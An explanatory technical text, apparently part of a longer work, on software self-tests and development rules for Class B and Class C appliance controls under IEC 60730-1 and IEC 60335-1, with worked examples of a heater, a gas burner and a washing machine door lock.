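Under the fifth edition of IEC 60335-1, the software has to detect a fault before the appliance stops meeting Clause 19. Suppose the heater's thermostat is short-circuited, the limit chip has a fault, and the walls of the test corner reach their temperature limit after four minutes. The chip has to detect its own fault and open the relay within those four minutes. Under the fifth edition of IEC 60730-1, the software instead has to detect the fault within a time the maker declares, and the assessor judges whether that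 time is short enough.

The CRC is the slowest of the running tests. On the STM32F0, it checks 41 KB of program in 656 blocks of 64 bytes, one every 10 ms, so a full check takes 6.6 seconds. The older library compares the remainder only at the end of the check. If a bit in the first block changes just after the library has read it, the current check will still pass and the next one will fail, about 13 seconds after the fault. That is soon enough for the heater, but it would be far too slow for a control that has to stop a motor within a second of someone opening a door, if the changed bit were in the code that stops the motor.

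Running the tests more often would shorten the delay. A step of the memory test takes 19 µs on this chip and a step of the CRC takes 30 µs, so together they use about 0.5 per cent of the processor's time. With a step every 2 ms, they would use 2.5 per cent, and the longest delay would fall to 2.6 seconds. The maker can also restrict the running CRC to the parts of the program that matter for safety. Version 4 stores a separate remainder for each kilobyte, so the library detects a wrong bit as soon as it has checked that kilobyte. At one kilobyte every 10 ms, the same 41 KB would take 0.4 seconds.

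The library needs little memory. According to STMicroelectronics, version 4 for the STM32C5 occupies about 7.6 KB of program memory and 216 bytes of working memory, and needs at least 200 bytes of stack.

Class B also allows a single processor with a functional test at start-up, so some appliances may not need tests while they run. STMicroelectronics gives the example of a washing machine, which its owner switches on for every wash, and advises makers to agree on this approach with the test institute case by case. The heater may stay on all winter, so with start-up tests alone, a fault could go unnoticed for months.

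### After a failed test

When a test fails, the library calls a routine whose code the appliance maker is meant to complete. As supplied, this routine is an empty loop. The program stays in the loop and no longer restarts the watchdog timers, which then reset the chip.

For the heater, the maker would first add an instruction to open the relay. The circuit should also hold the relay open whenever the chip gives no signal, because the program cannot control the chip's pins during a reset. After the reset, the start-up tests run again. If the fault is permanent, they fail again and the heater never starts.

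If the cause was a brief disturbance, the tests pass and the heater starts heating again by itself. That may be acceptable for a heater, but not for an appliance with dangerous moving parts, such as a food mixer. The maker can program the appliance to record the failure in permanent memory and stay off until someone presses a button or a technician examines it.

The routine also has to work on a damaged chip. For instance, it cannot use the stack if the stack pointer has failed. If the running test finds that the clock crystal's frequency is wrong or its signal is missing, the library switches the processor to an oscillator inside the chip so that the program can still shut the appliance down.

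Makers cannot easily break one memory cell in a working chip to see how their program responds. Version 4 of the library can therefore report a failure on demand, and STMicroelectronics requires makers to use this feature to check the response. The feature does not imitate a real fault in the processor, so it does not test whether the library would detect one. For its related library under IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety in industry, STMicroelectronics used fault injection to measure how well the tests detect faults.

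### What a pass proves

A pass shows that the parts under test behaved as specified at the time of the test. The tests mainly detect permanent faults. If a disturbance changes a bit and the program overwrites it a few milliseconds later, a test that runs every few seconds will probably miss the change. Unlike Class C, Class B does not require a test of whether the processor decodes and executes its instructions correctly. A serious fault of that kind would probably make the CRC or flow-counter checks fail, but a fault in a rarely used instruction might not.

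Certification of a library does not cover the appliance that uses it. STMicroelectronics says UL has certified the library. UL (2025), in a certificate for the company's safety-related software components, describes such components as intended for complete equipment, which needs its own investigation. VDE passed NXP's routines but left compliance with Clause 19 to whoever builds them into a product.

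The self-tests are also software and can contain systematic faults. STMicroelectronics' *X-CUBE-CLASSB self test library software errata* (2024) describes two. In one, a processor test can report a failure on a working chip if the application has left certain flags set. The other affects chips with a data cache, a small, fast store for copies of data from the working memory. The library switches the cache off during the March test. If an interrupt arrives at the wrong moment, its routine may use incorrect data, and the library does not report the error. The company published workarounds for both.

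The tests also cannot show that the program is correct. According to STMicroelectronics, the two standards define these tests to detect random hardware faults. The thermostat program that stops reading its thermistor after eighteen hours would pass the CRC, because the development tools calculated the expected remainder from the same faulty program. Its main loop would still restart the watchdogs. A plausibility check on a separate schedule might detect that the temperature had not changed for hours with the element on, but only if someone had included that check. A CRC over a neural network's weights would show only that they matched the weights its maker had stored.

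## Class C protection in a gas burner control

A gas boiler heats water with an unattended flame. If the flame goes out and the valve stays open, gas mixes with the air in the combustion chamber until a spark or a hot surface ignites it. Natural gas, which is mostly methane, can explode when it makes up about 5 to 15 per cent of the mixture. A 20 kW burner uses roughly 0.56 litres of gas a second. Three seconds without a flame release about 1.7 litres, enough to form up to 33 litres of explosive mixture, and a minute could release enough to form 670 litres.

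The control that has to close the valve is Class C because its failure alone can lead to an explosion. Two standards deal specifically with burner controls. The first, IEC 60730-2-5, is a Part 2 of the controls standard. Its fifth edition appeared in April 2026, and CENELEC adopted it for Europe in June. The second, the European standard *EN 298:2022*, puts the burner control and any independent flame detector in Class C, but puts the function that resets the control after a fault in Class B.

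### From purge to shut-off

A burner with a fan typically goes through these steps each time the thermostat switches it on:

1. The control reads the flame sensor while the gas valves are still shut. A flame signal at this point is probably false, and the control does not go on to open the valves.
2. The fan blows air through the combustion chamber and the flue to clear out any gas left there. This is the pre-purge.
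3. The igniter starts to spark, and the control opens the gas valve.
4. The control waits for a flame signal. If none arrives within a fixed period, the safety time, it closes the valve.
5. While the burner runs, the control keeps checking the signal and closes the valve if the flame disappears.
6. When the thermostat switches off, the control closes the valve. The fan may run a little longer to clear the chamber.

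The standards define these intervals but leave many of the actual times to the standards for particular appliances, as a note in the 2026 text that CENELEC adopted states. For example, Siemens gas burner controls include models with pre-purge times of 7, 20 and 31.5 seconds, all with a safety time of 3 seconds. If a fan supplies one chamber volume of air every five seconds and the air mixes evenly with the gas, a 20-second purge leaves e⁻⁴, or about 2 per cent, of the original gas. A mixture with 10 per cent gas would fall to 0.2 per cent, far too little to burn.

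The time allowed for reacting to a lost flame also varies. *Methods of Flame Detection*, a guide from the flame detector maker Fireye, gives a range from under one second to four seconds, depending on the applicable code and the design.

After a safety shut-down, the control may go into lock-out, which prevents another start. A non-volatile lock-out ends only when someone resets the control by hand. A volatile one also ends when the power goes off and comes back. *EN 298:2022* warns that a thermostat's switching can also end a volatile lock-out, so the burner might try to start again with nobody present.

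Installers can check much of this sequence from outside. In a data sheet, Siemens (2004) tells them to start the burner with the flame probe disconnected, which should cause a lock-out at the end of the safety time. They then cut off the gas while the burner is running, which should cause an immediate lock-out or, on some models, a single restart before lock-out. For another control, Siemens adds a test in which installers start the burner with stray light on the flame detector, which should cause a lock-out within 40 seconds.

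These checks do not cover faults inside the control. For a first internal fault, *EN 298:2022* allows much the same reactions as the controls standard, but a safety shut-down must happen within 3 seconds. The fault may go undetected until the next start-up only if the control is designed to run for less than 24 hours at a time.

### The faults that Class C adds

Texas Instruments compares the Class B and Class C faults. The requirements for clocks, inputs and outputs are the same in both classes. The main differences are as follows.

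| Component | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|
| Registers and program counter | Stuck-at | DC fault |
| Instruction decoding and execution | Not required | Wrong decoding or execution |
| Addressing and data paths in the processor | Not required | DC fault |
| Interrupts | None, or too frequent | The same, for different sources |
| Program memory | Any single wrong bit | Any one or two wrong bits |
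| Working memory | DC fault | DC fault and dynamic cross-links |
| Memory addressing | Stuck-at | DC fault |
| Internal data path | Stuck-at, or wrong address | DC fault, or wrong or multiple addresses |
| External messages | One or two wrong bits | Up to three wrong bits |
| Monitoring devices and comparators | Not required | Any output outside their specification |

A DC fault is either a stuck-at fault or a short circuit between signal lines. The checkerboard patterns described earlier can reveal both.

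Renesas has published VDE-certified Class C self-test libraries. *RA Family IEC60730/60335 Self test Library for RA MCU (CM33 Class-C)* (2025) covers larger chips, and *RA Family IEC 60730/60335 Self Test Library for RA0 MCU (CM23 Class-C)* (2026) covers small ones. Both refer to the fifth edition of IEC 60730-1 with its 2015 and 2020 amendments. The libraries test the processor, both kinds of memory and the clock, and use a watchdog to monitor the program's progress. As with the Class B library, the appliance maker must add tests for messages, inputs and outputs.

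**Wrong instructions.** Suppose the burner's flame amplifier delivers its reading as a signed byte, an eight-bit number from −128 to 127. The reading is about 90 with a flame and near zero without one. It might be −3, for example, which the chip stores as 11111101. The program widens the byte to 32 bits and then checks whether the result is at least 40.

The Renesas chips use Arm processors, which have one instruction for widening signed bytes and another for unsigned bytes. Their codes differ in a single bit. If a fault in the decoder made the chip carry out the unsigned version every time, −3 would become 253, and a chamber with no flame would look like one with a strong flame. A register test could still pass because the registers hold whatever the program writes to them. The CRC could also pass because the program in memory has not changed.

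Renesas looks for such faults with an equivalence class test, which groups similar instructions and runs them on selected inputs, including extreme values. For the signed-byte instruction, a test could load 11111101 and expect −3. An input of 90 would not reveal the fault because both instructions give 90.

The libraries do not test every instruction directly. Some count as covered because testing another instruction would reveal the same fault. The test excludes others, including the one that switches interrupts on and off. It also excludes the registers of the interrupt controller. According to Renesas, the libraries test individual instructions only as a means of detecting random permanent faults in the processor core.

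A simple checksum adds up all the bytes of a program. It always detects one wrong bit but can miss two. For example, if the bit worth 4 changes from 0 to 1 in one byte and from 1 to 0 in another, the sum stays the same.

A CRC is better, but its divisor has to be long enough. The four-digit divisor 1011 from the earlier example misses two wrong bits that are seven places apart, because 1011 divides 10000001 without a remainder. The most common 32-bit divisor misses two wrong bits only if they are at least about 4.3 billion places apart. That is more than 500 MB, far beyond the memory of a burner's chip. Renesas uses a 32-bit CRC.

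**Cross-links in memory.** In a dynamic cross-link, a change in one memory cell disturbs another cell. The March C- test finds many of these faults, but it can miss interference within a word when it works on whole words. The library for Renesas' small chips adds a word-oriented test, whose patterns vary within the word.

For the larger chips, Renesas adds a test called walkpat. It fills the memory with a pattern, inverts one cell and reads all the others to see whether any has changed. It then restores the cell, reads the others again and moves to the next cell. After testing every cell, it repeats the process with the opposite pattern. For *n* cells this takes 4*n*(*n* − 1) reads of other cells.

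With one byte as a cell, the test would need about 268 million reads to cover 8 KB of memory, compared with about 82,000 operations for March C-. Even at one read per clock cycle, a 48 MHz chip would take 5.6 seconds. Both libraries therefore divide the memory into blocks. Blocks of 256 bytes would reduce the reads to 8.4 million and the time to under 0.2 seconds, but the test would no longer check for cross-links between blocks.

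**Faulty monitors.** A comparator that always reports agreement appears to work as long as its inputs match. The control can test it at start-up by deliberately giving it two different values. Flame detectors need a similar check because some ultraviolet tubes can continue to signal a flame after it has gone out. A self-checking detector may briefly block the light with a shutter and confirm that the signal disappears. *EN 298:2022* makes an exception for non-permanent operation, where assessors disregard internal faults in the circuit that checks such tubes.

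### One channel or two

The fifth edition of IEC 60730-1 permits three basic structures for Class C:

- one channel with periodic self-tests and monitoring;
- two identical channels with comparison;
- two diverse channels with comparison.

A channel here is a set of parts that can carry out the protective function by itself. In the burner control, it would read the flame signal, detect whether there is a flame, and switch off the valve if there is none.

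In a single-channel design, one processor controls the burner and tests itself while the burner runs. An independent monitor, such as a watchdog with its own clock, checks that the program runs in the right order and at the right time. The monitor must be able to shut off the gas without the processor. This design needs few parts, but a fault can go undetected until the next self-test, and the flame might go out in the meantime.

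In a two-channel design, two processors compute the result separately. Either a separate comparator compares their results, or each processor checks the other's. If each processor also controls its own switch in series with the valve's power supply, either one can cut off the gas.

### A wrong flame reading in one channel

Suppose the burner has two identical channels and the decoder fault described above occurs in channel 1. A brief interruption in the gas supply puts out the flame, and then gas starts flowing again.

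1. The amplifier's reading drops from 90 to −3.
2. Channel 1 turns this into 253 and concludes that there is a flame. Channel 2 gets −3 and concludes that there is none.
3. The processors exchange results every 100 milliseconds and find that they disagree.
4. After three disagreements in a row, both processors open their switches. The valve closes and the control locks out.

The designer has to allow for some disagreement because two working channels never measure exactly the same value. With a weak flame, one might read 41 and the other 39, on opposite sides of the limit of 40. Waiting for three disagreements adds only 0.3 seconds and avoids many needless lock-outs. A much longer wait could use up the time allowed for closing the valve.

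The comparison finds this fault only when the flame goes out. While the burner is lit, both channels read 90, even though channel 1 can no longer detect a missing flame. If channel 2 then develops the same fault, nothing will close the valve when the flame goes out. Two-channel controls therefore need self-tests as well. *Safety Manual BurnerTronic BT300* (2022), from the German manufacturer LAMTEC, specifies a diagnostic test interval of 24 hours for the redundant parts, the same as the interval between the first and second faults in a Class C assessment.

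The second channel helps much less when a single event damages both channels. *EN 298:2022* defines a common cause failure as the failure of different items from a single event, where neither failure causes the other. A short circuit in the valve's cable, for example, could send a large current through two relays in series and weld both sets of contacts. The standard therefore requires protection such as a fuse or a current limit, and a test that the control can still cut the valve's supply after the short circuit.

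In its safety calculation, LAMTEC estimates that 2 per cent of failures have a common cause, or 1 per cent of failures that the diagnostics detect. If each channel has a one in a thousand chance of failing dangerously in a year, the chance that both fail independently within 24 hours of each other is about one in 180 million, as calculated earlier for two transistors. Under the same assumption, the chance that a single event disables both is about one in 50,000 at the 2 per cent rate, which is more than 3,000 times as high.

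### The same programming error in both channels

If both processors and decoders work perfectly but the programmer has declared the flame reading as an unsigned byte, the compiler uses the unsigned instruction. Both channels then read −3 as 253 and register a flame, so the valve stays open. The boiler is no longer producing heat, so the thermostat does not switch it off either.

The self-tests pass because the processor correctly carries out the instruction in its program. The installer's checks may pass too. If the amplifier reads +2 when cold and drifts to −3 only after an hour of use, an installer who cuts off the gas soon after installation will see the expected lock-out. The error appears only if the flame fails once the amplifier is warm, and it then affects both channels at once.

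The calculated failure rates do not include this error. For the burner control part of the BT300, without an optional module, LAMTEC gives a rate of 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour, or a chance of about one in 6,700 a year. The company calculates such values from component failure rates, and a programming error has no such rate.

### What diverse channels can catch

Diverse channels carry out the same function but may use different processors, programs written by separate teams, or different methods of calculation. If a second team correctly treats the flame reading as a signed number, its channel gets −3 while the first gets 253. The channels disagree and the valve closes, just as it did with the decoder fault.

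This works only if the teams make different mistakes. If both work from a specification that wrongly describes the amplifier's output as a number from 0 to 255, their programs would both read −3 as 253, even if written in different languages for different chips. Even with a correct specification, both teams can overlook the same unusual situation, such as a reading below zero.

The channels may also share parts. If both read the same amplifier and it sticks at 90, even two faultless programs will report a flame whether or not one is burning. Separate sensors of different types could solve this, such as a probe that measures the electric current through the flame and a detector for its ultraviolet light.

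Whether the second sensor makes the burner safer depends on how the control combines the two signals. If the valve stays open only while both sensors signal a flame, one false signal cannot keep the gas flowing, although a failed sensor may shut down a healthy burner. If either signal is enough, the second sensor makes the burner less safe, because a false signal from either one can keep the valve open without a flame. Siemens permits both types of sensor on one of its burner controls but, for safety reasons, allows only one to be active at a time, except for a short period during ignition.

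## The history of software rules for appliance controls

Two IEC committees wrote the requirements for Class B and Class C software over about thirty years, as electronics replaced mechanical parts in protective functions. TC 72 is responsible for automatic controls and IEC 60730-1, and TC 61 is responsible for household appliances and IEC 60335-1.

| Year | Standard | Main change for electronics and software |
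|---|---|---|
| 1986 | IEC 60730-1, first edition | General rules for automatic controls |
| 1994 | IEC 60730-1, amendment to the second edition | Requirements for electronic controls |
| 1999 | IEC 60730-1, third edition | Annex H and the three software classes in place |
| 2004 | IEC 60335-1, amendment to the fourth edition | Class B or C software in protective electronic circuits |
| 2010 | IEC 60730-1, fourth edition | First and second faults; techniques from IEC 61508-3 |
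| 2013 | IEC 60730-1, fifth edition | Functions that people operate remotely |
| 2020 | IEC 60335-1, sixth edition | Annex U on security |
| 2022 | IEC 60730-1, sixth edition | Smart controls; Annex H limited to functional safety |
| 2025 | IEC 60335-1, amendment to the sixth edition | New software definitions, including partitioning |

### From cam timers to programs

Older washing machines had a cam timer, in which a small motor slowly turned a shaft with a row of notched discs. Each disc opened and closed one switch, such as the one for the water valve or the heater. A separate thermostat opened a contact when the water was hot enough. To change the washing program, the manufacturer had to cut different discs.

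A microcontroller can replace both devices with a program, a few sensors and some relays. *Functional Safety of Electronics and Software* (Smith, 2019) lists lower cost, smaller size, easier reuse and greater functionality among the reasons for such changes. A manufacturer can use the same circuit board in several models and change only the program.

Smith, an engineer at UL, gives protection against excessive current as an example of how this affected safety testing. A test house can use a fixed series of tests to establish how reliable a fuse is. If a program instead measures the current and cuts it off when it is too high, those tests are no longer enough.

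Software does not wear out, so running a program thousands of times under the same conditions reveals nothing new. The tester would have to vary the conditions, and there are far too many to try. A cam timer with 60 positions goes through all of them in one wash. A program with three bytes of changing data has 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible states. Checking them all at one state per second would take 194 days, and a fourth byte would extend this to 136 years.

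*Software Safety and Certification* (Cox, 2004) describes how engineers came to accept that testing alone could not make programmable systems safe, and that they needed new methods of design and assessment. Cox, who worked at UL, doesn't mention a particular accident that led them to this view.

Electronics also made controls vulnerable to electrical disturbances, even when their programs were correct. A voltage spike lasting a few millionths of a second can change a bit in a chip's memory, though it has no effect on a bimetal disc. The earliest standard in Smith's timeline of functional safety, UL 991 from the 1980s, contains tests for such conditions. Testers expose the electronics to voltage dips, static discharges, humidity, vibration and other stresses, and check the protective function before, during and after each one. The product passes only if the function still works or the product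 has entered a safe state.

### The origins of Annex H and UL 1998

IEC published the first edition of IEC 60730-1 in 1986 and amended it four years later (IEC, 1990). The second edition followed in October 1993, and IEC published *Amendment 1* to that edition in November 1994. According to IEC's catalogue, this amendment includes "requirements for electronic controls". Annex H later had almost exactly this phrase as its title, so it probably dates from the 1994 amendment, although the 1990 amendment may have contained an earlier version.

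Annex H existed by April 1999, because the scope of the third edition refers to it by name for controls that contain electronic devices. That edition also had the older definitions of Classes A, B and C. Smith's timeline fits these dates. It places IEC 60730, the burner standard EN 298 and UL 1998 in the 1990s, although IEC 60730 is older.

Under the second edition of UL 1998, as Cox describes it, the developer first analyses what could cause harm in the particular product and how it could happen. The software must then detect every failure of the microelectronics that this analysis identifies, whereas under Annex H the class of a control function determines which faults the software must detect. The parts Cox lists, including registers, the program counter, the clock and both kinds of memory, are largely the same as those in Annex H. UL 1998 sets objectives for testing but leaves the choice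 of methods open because software functions vary so much.

UL 1998 addresses much more than broken hardware. ULSE's *Software in Programmable Components* (2013), a later edition of the standard, lists timing faults, endless loops and "incorrect signs" in its scope. The gas burner program that read −3 as 253 had an error of the last type. Reviewers have to look for the types of error listed in the scope, though they may not find every instance.

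UL 1998 applies only where another standard or safety requirement refers to it. For example, the US federal safety rule for automatic garage door openers incorporated the 2013 edition of UL 1998 by reference.

### The influence of IEC 61508

IEC 61508 came from work on computer-controlled plant and machinery. The Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator, published guidelines on programmable electronic systems. According to Brazendale (1995), these appeared in 1987, and the responses showed a demand for a standard that could apply to any industry.

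In 1995 the new standard was still a draft, numbered IEC 1508, so its final version cannot have been the model for the 1994 amendment, although experts working on the two may have shared ideas. Its later influence on the appliance rules is easier to trace. The second edition of UL 1998 refers to it for definitions, and in 2010 IEC added software techniques from the new standard's third part to subclause H.11.12 of the controls standard. These techniques are meant to prevent design errors, which self-tests cannot find.

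The 2010 edition also adopted levels for electromagnetic disturbance tests from the appliance standard. According to Intertek (2026), such tests are still one of the three main parts of an Annex H evaluation, along with the hardware and software assessments.

### Software in the appliance standard

IEC 60335-1 got its rule on software classes about ten years after the controls standard got its requirements for electronics. The rule, subclause 22.46, was not in the original fourth edition of 2001. According to the interpretation sheet of February 2007, the first amendment to that edition, from 2004, added it. The amended text also contains the one-page Annex R described earlier.

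The published documents do not explain the change, but an obvious reason is that the Clause 19 tests with a broken chip are enough only while a separate device, such as a bimetal cut-out, provides the protection. If a program provides it, the tester also has to know whether the program will detect a failure of its own chip.

Appliance makers' shift from buying finished controls to building their own may also have contributed. A maker that buys a finished thermostat can choose one that already complies with IEC 60730, but if it puts its own program on its own circuit board, the appliance standard needs a way to evaluate the software directly.

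### Remote control and security

The next changes came after appliances began to connect to networks. In the fifth edition of the controls standard, IEC (2013) added requirements for functions that people operate remotely. Someone who switches on the room heater by phone from work cannot see, as a person in the room could, that a towel is covering its grille.

Seven years later, the sixth edition of IEC 60335-1 extended Annex R to the management of software for external communication and revised the communication requirements in Tables R.1 and R.2. It also added Annex U, which is meant to protect appliances that communicate through public networks from unauthorised access and the effects of transmission failures.

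Measures against random faults do not stop someone from sending a false message on purpose. Suppose the heater receives its temperature setting as the four-bit message 1101, followed by the CRC remainder 001 from the earlier example. If interference changes the message to 1001, the remainder no longer matches and the heater rejects the message. But an attacker can do the same division for 1001 and send it with the correct remainder, 110, and the heater will accept it. To detect the false message, the heater needs evidence of who sent it, such as a code that only the holder of a secret key can calculate.

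The 2013 edition of UL 1998, by contrast, covers failures in data communication, including messages from a false sender, but leaves remote software updates and protection against network attacks to other standards, such as UL 5500 and UL 2900-1.

The sixth edition of IEC 60730-1, which CENELEC adopted for Europe in 2024, explicitly includes "smart enabled controls" in its scope, such as controls in smart grids and those that people operate from a computer or phone. A 1994 amendment had dealt specifically with electronics. The sixth edition kept Annex H only for functional safety, probably because electronics had become too common in controls by 2022 to treat as a special case.

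The same edition reduced the number of test samples from three to one, while requiring analysis. The foreword does not explain why. Extra samples help reveal differences between units, but they would add little for software.

### The 2025 amendment and delays between standards

*Amendment 1* to the current appliance standard appeared in October 2025. It defines communication software as software that enables remote communication through public networks, and it also introduces the terms safety-related software and partitioning. According to a note, partitioning helps when safety and non-safety modules share the same components. For example, a single chip in a heater might run both its phone connection and its temperature limit.

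The amendment also applied Table R.1 to software that protects users from harmful light. Some appliances contain a lamp, behind a door or removable cover, whose light could injure someone. If an electronic circuit has to protect the user when the door opens, the tester introduces one fault at a time into the circuit and checks that the light stays within safe limits, then checks again during electromagnetic disturbances. If the circuit is programmable, its software must also contain measures against the faults in Table R.1.

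New requirements in the controls standard, IEC 60730-1, can take years to reach the appliance standard, IEC 60335-1. The 2020 edition of the appliance standard cited the 2013 edition of the controls standard with its 2015 amendment. A dated reference applies only to the edition it cites, so the appliance standard did not switch to the 2022 edition of the controls standard until its 2025 amendment.

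### TC 61's position on AI

TC 61 submitted a strategic business plan to IEC's management board in November 2025. The plan (IEC, 2025) mentions AI once, when it describes standards as vital for managing risks, including those from new technologies "such as AI and DC supply". It does not specify which uses of AI or which risks it means.

The plan covers direct-current (DC) supply in much more detail than AI. The committee intends to analyse its existing standards for gaps, and it has asked an ad hoc group to consider whether appliances with a DC supply need new requirements. The plan includes no similar task for AI. The objectives for the next three to five years include standards for pet-care appliances, electric hangers and washer-dryers, but not AI. They also include further guidance on functional safety with programmable circuits, and the committee has a working group on household service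 robots. Either the guidance or the working group could lead to work on learned policies.

The committee says it generally sets standards reactively, to avoid impeding development, but also uses proactive approaches. It considers the appliance industry mature and its current standards sufficient for most products. Frequent amendments address safety problems that emerge in use and allow manufacturers to certify new features. A new international standard usually starts from an existing regional or national one. In the plan, the committee argues that it can only react to some hazards to children, because children's behaviour is unpredictable.

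This approach is reasonable because a committee that writes a test before a product exists has to guess how the product will work and fail, and a wrong guess could block a safer design. The committee can also start work fairly quickly, because it holds a plenary meeting about every six months and may form a new group when it decides that an emerging technology needs one.

The disadvantage is that people may get hurt before a rule exists, and the rule then takes years to reach products. IEC published the sixth edition in September 2020 and recommended that countries adopt it one to three years later. The new Part 1 also can be used only with Part 2s that the committees have based on it. In July 2026, the European standards organisations still expected to publish 121 product-specific standards within a year, according to CEN-CENELEC's *50 Years of CENELEC/TC 61 Keeping Household Appliances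 Safe*. Of these, 89 were open for public comment and about 32 had reached the final vote.

Such delays matter more for a product that changes after its sale. A manufacturer could send new weights to every robot of a model overnight, and an error in them would reach every home with that robot at once. A committee that reacts to problems would learn of the error only after it had begun to affect the robots' behavior.

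CEN-CENELEC's July 2026 update does not mention AI. It announces a further European amendment to Part 1, due by the end of the year, but that amendment is a response to restrictions the European Commission had raised about the previous edition. As of December 2026, neither TC 61 nor TC 72 appears to have published requirements specifically for AI.

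## A washing machine recall and the measures against design errors

In December 2022 Samsung recalled about 663,500 top-loading washing machines in the United States because they could catch fire, and offered a software update as the remedy. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's notice, *Samsung Recalls Top Load Washing Machines Due to Fire Hazard*, describes the hazard as a short circuit and overheating. Samsung had received 51 reports of smoking, melting, overheating or fire. Ten of these involved property damage, and three people reported injuries from smoke inhalation.

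The notice does not give a software cause. Samsung's *Important Software Repair Announcement for Recall of Certain Top-Load Washers* (2022) places the overheating in the control panel but does not explain it either. The original program may have contained no error, since software can sometimes compensate for weak hardware, for example by switching off a part before it gets too hot. Or the original program may have overloaded a component. Samsung promised to repair any control panel that still needed it after the update, which fits both explanations.

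Class B self-tests would probably have detected nothing before the overheating began, because a part elsewhere on the circuit board can be overloaded without affecting the microcontroller. A plausibility check could have detected the problem, but only if the designers had included a way to measure that part's current or temperature.

A 2014 recall of smoke alarms had a clearer software cause. The Nest Wave feature of the Nest Protect alarm let people silence a false alarm by waving an arm 0.6 to 2.4 metres away. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Nest Labs Suspends Sale of Smoke and Carbon Monoxide Detector*, the alarm could mistake other movements for a deliberate wave. People near a fire are likely to move about, and CPSC's *Nest Labs Recalls to Repair Nest Protect Smoke CO Alarms* (2014) warns that such activity could keep the alarm from sounding immediately. The recall covered about 440,000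 alarms. Smoke alarms have their own standards, but the same kind of error can occur in an appliance.

Self-tests would have passed here too, because nothing was broken. The sensor detected real movement, and the processor correctly applied the program's rule for recognising a wave. The rule was wrong for a fire, which makes this a systematic fault.

### The V-model

The standards address systematic faults mainly through rules for developing software. Subclause H.11.12.3 in the fifth edition of IEC 60730-1 requires makers of Class B and Class C software to follow the process in its Figure H.1, or another disciplined process with design and test phases. In this kind of process, called a V-model, engineers work down one side of the V from a general specification to the code, then up the other side from small tests to large ones. The clauses that VDE checked for the NXP library pair up as follows.

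| Level | Specification | Matching test |
|---|---|---|
| Whole safety function | Software safety requirements (H.11.12.3.2.1) | Validation (H.11.12.3.3.3) |
| Modules working together | Architecture (H.11.12.3.2.2) | Integration test (H.11.12.3.3.2) |
| Single module | Module design (H.11.12.3.2.3) | Module test (H.11.12.3.3.1) |

Testers plan each test from the specification at the same level, not from the code. A tester who worked out the expected result by reading the code would probably repeat the programmer's mistake and count the wrong result as correct.

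Reviewers also compare each specification with the one above it, and the code with the module design, before anyone runs the program. The standard calls this static analysis. For the NXP library, VDE recorded reviews and a code walk-through, in which engineers read through the source code together.

Standards for industrial machines take the same approach. *Safety-related application software for machinery*, from the German accident insurance association DGUV, describes the V-model as the standards' essential requirement for preventing dangerous systematic errors.

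Annex R of the appliance standard, IEC 60335-1, has five tables on development. The titles below come from the 2020 edition, and the examples are typical of development work.

| Table | Title | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| R.3 | Semi-formal methods | State diagrams, truth tables |
| R.4 | Software architecture specification | Division into modules, data flow, interrupts, timing |
| R.5 | Module design specification | Each module's function, interfaces and data |
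| R.6 | Design and coding standards | Naming rules, forbidden language features |
| R.7 | Software safety validation | Tests with normal inputs and with faults |

Semi-formal methods are diagrams and tables that follow stricter rules than ordinary prose. A state diagram for a washing machine might have boxes for "stopped", "spinning" and "coasting", with an arrow for each permitted change. An engineer can check whether any arrow leads from "spinning" to an unlocked door. The diagram is still less exact than mathematics, and two engineers may interpret it differently.

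Coding standards restrict what programmers may write. For instance, the programming language C allows a program to copy a large number into a variable too small to hold it, and many coding standards forbid this.

The development rules are almost the same for Class B and Class C. In this part of VDE's checklist, only one clause applies solely to Class C, and it requires additional analysis during hardware development. By contrast, the requirements in the second edition of IEC 61508-3, the software part of the general functional safety standard, vary with how much the safety function has to reduce risk (IEC, 2010).

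### From a rule about the door to a test record

The requirement "The drum must not turn while the door is open" leaves out much that a programmer needs to know, such as whether the door may open while the drum is coasting to a stop and how quickly the motor must lose power.

DEKRA's *Test Report IEC 60335-2-7, IEC 60335-2-11* (2023), on a washer-dryer from the Chinese manufacturer Hisense, gives the limits in the 2019 standard for washing machines. The door must stay shut while the drum turns faster than 60 revolutions a minute if the drum can store more than 1,500 joules of rotational energy or if its rim can move faster than 20 metres a second (40 for a drum that turns about a vertical axis). If the door of a front-loading machine can open, the motor has to lose power before the gap exceeds 50 mm.

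Less energetic machines may let the door open at higher speeds. They must then switch off the motor or slow the drum so that it turns no faster than 60 r/min within seven seconds of the door opening by 50 mm.

Suppose a front-loading machine's drum is 50 cm across, has 5 kg of metal at its rim and spins at 1,400 r/min. The rim moves at π × 0.5 × 1,400 ÷ 60, or about 37 metres a second, and the drum stores about 3,400 J. Both values are above the limits, so the machine needs a lock. At 60 r/min, the rim moves at 1.6 metres a second and the drum stores about 6 J.

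**Safety requirements.** The manufacturer can now replace the original sentence with two requirements:

- SR-1: The door stays locked while the drum turns faster than 60 r/min.
- SR-2: The motor has no power unless the door is closed, and loses power before the door has opened by 50 mm.

Annex H also calls for a response time and a software class. If someone pulls the edge of the door at one metre a second, the gap reaches 50 mm after 50 milliseconds (ms). Suppose the program reads the door switch every 10 ms and acts after two readings show an open door, and the motor's relay takes another 10 ms to open. The motor then loses power within 30 ms, which is soon enough.

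The washing machine standard also sets the software class. If the lock, whatever its design, relies on a programmable circuit, the software must include measures against the faults in Table R.1, which correspond to Class B.

The designers choose an architecture that divides the software into four modules, one each to measure the drum's speed, control the lock, control the motor and run the washing program. The washing program can send a request to open the door, but only the lock module can withdraw the bolt. An error in the washing program therefore cannot release the door by itself, as long as that program cannot overwrite the lock module's data.

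The 2025 amendment to IEC 60335-1 calls this software separation. Manufacturers can achieve it with separate microprocessors, or with a single microprocessor that has separated routines, dedicated memory, and checks on timing and errors.

**Module design.** The lock module withdraws the bolt only if the motor is off, the speed sensor's signal is plausible and the speed is at most 50 r/min. This threshold is 10 r/min below the legal limit to allow for measurement error.

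The plausibility condition is necessary because the sensor sends a pulse each time the drum turns, and the pulses stop whether the drum has stopped or the sensor's wire has broken. A heavy drum cannot stop instantly, so if the pulses suddenly disappear at high speed, the module treats the sensor as faulty and keeps the door locked for two minutes.

**Module tests.** The tester uses this design to plan the following cases, including values just on either side of the limit.

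| Motor | Speed signal | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 0 r/min | Unlock |
| Off | 50 r/min | Unlock |
| Off | 51 r/min | Stay locked |
| On | 0 r/min | Stay locked |
| Off | 1,400 r/min | Stay locked |
| Off | Pulses disappear at 1,400 r/min | Stay locked |

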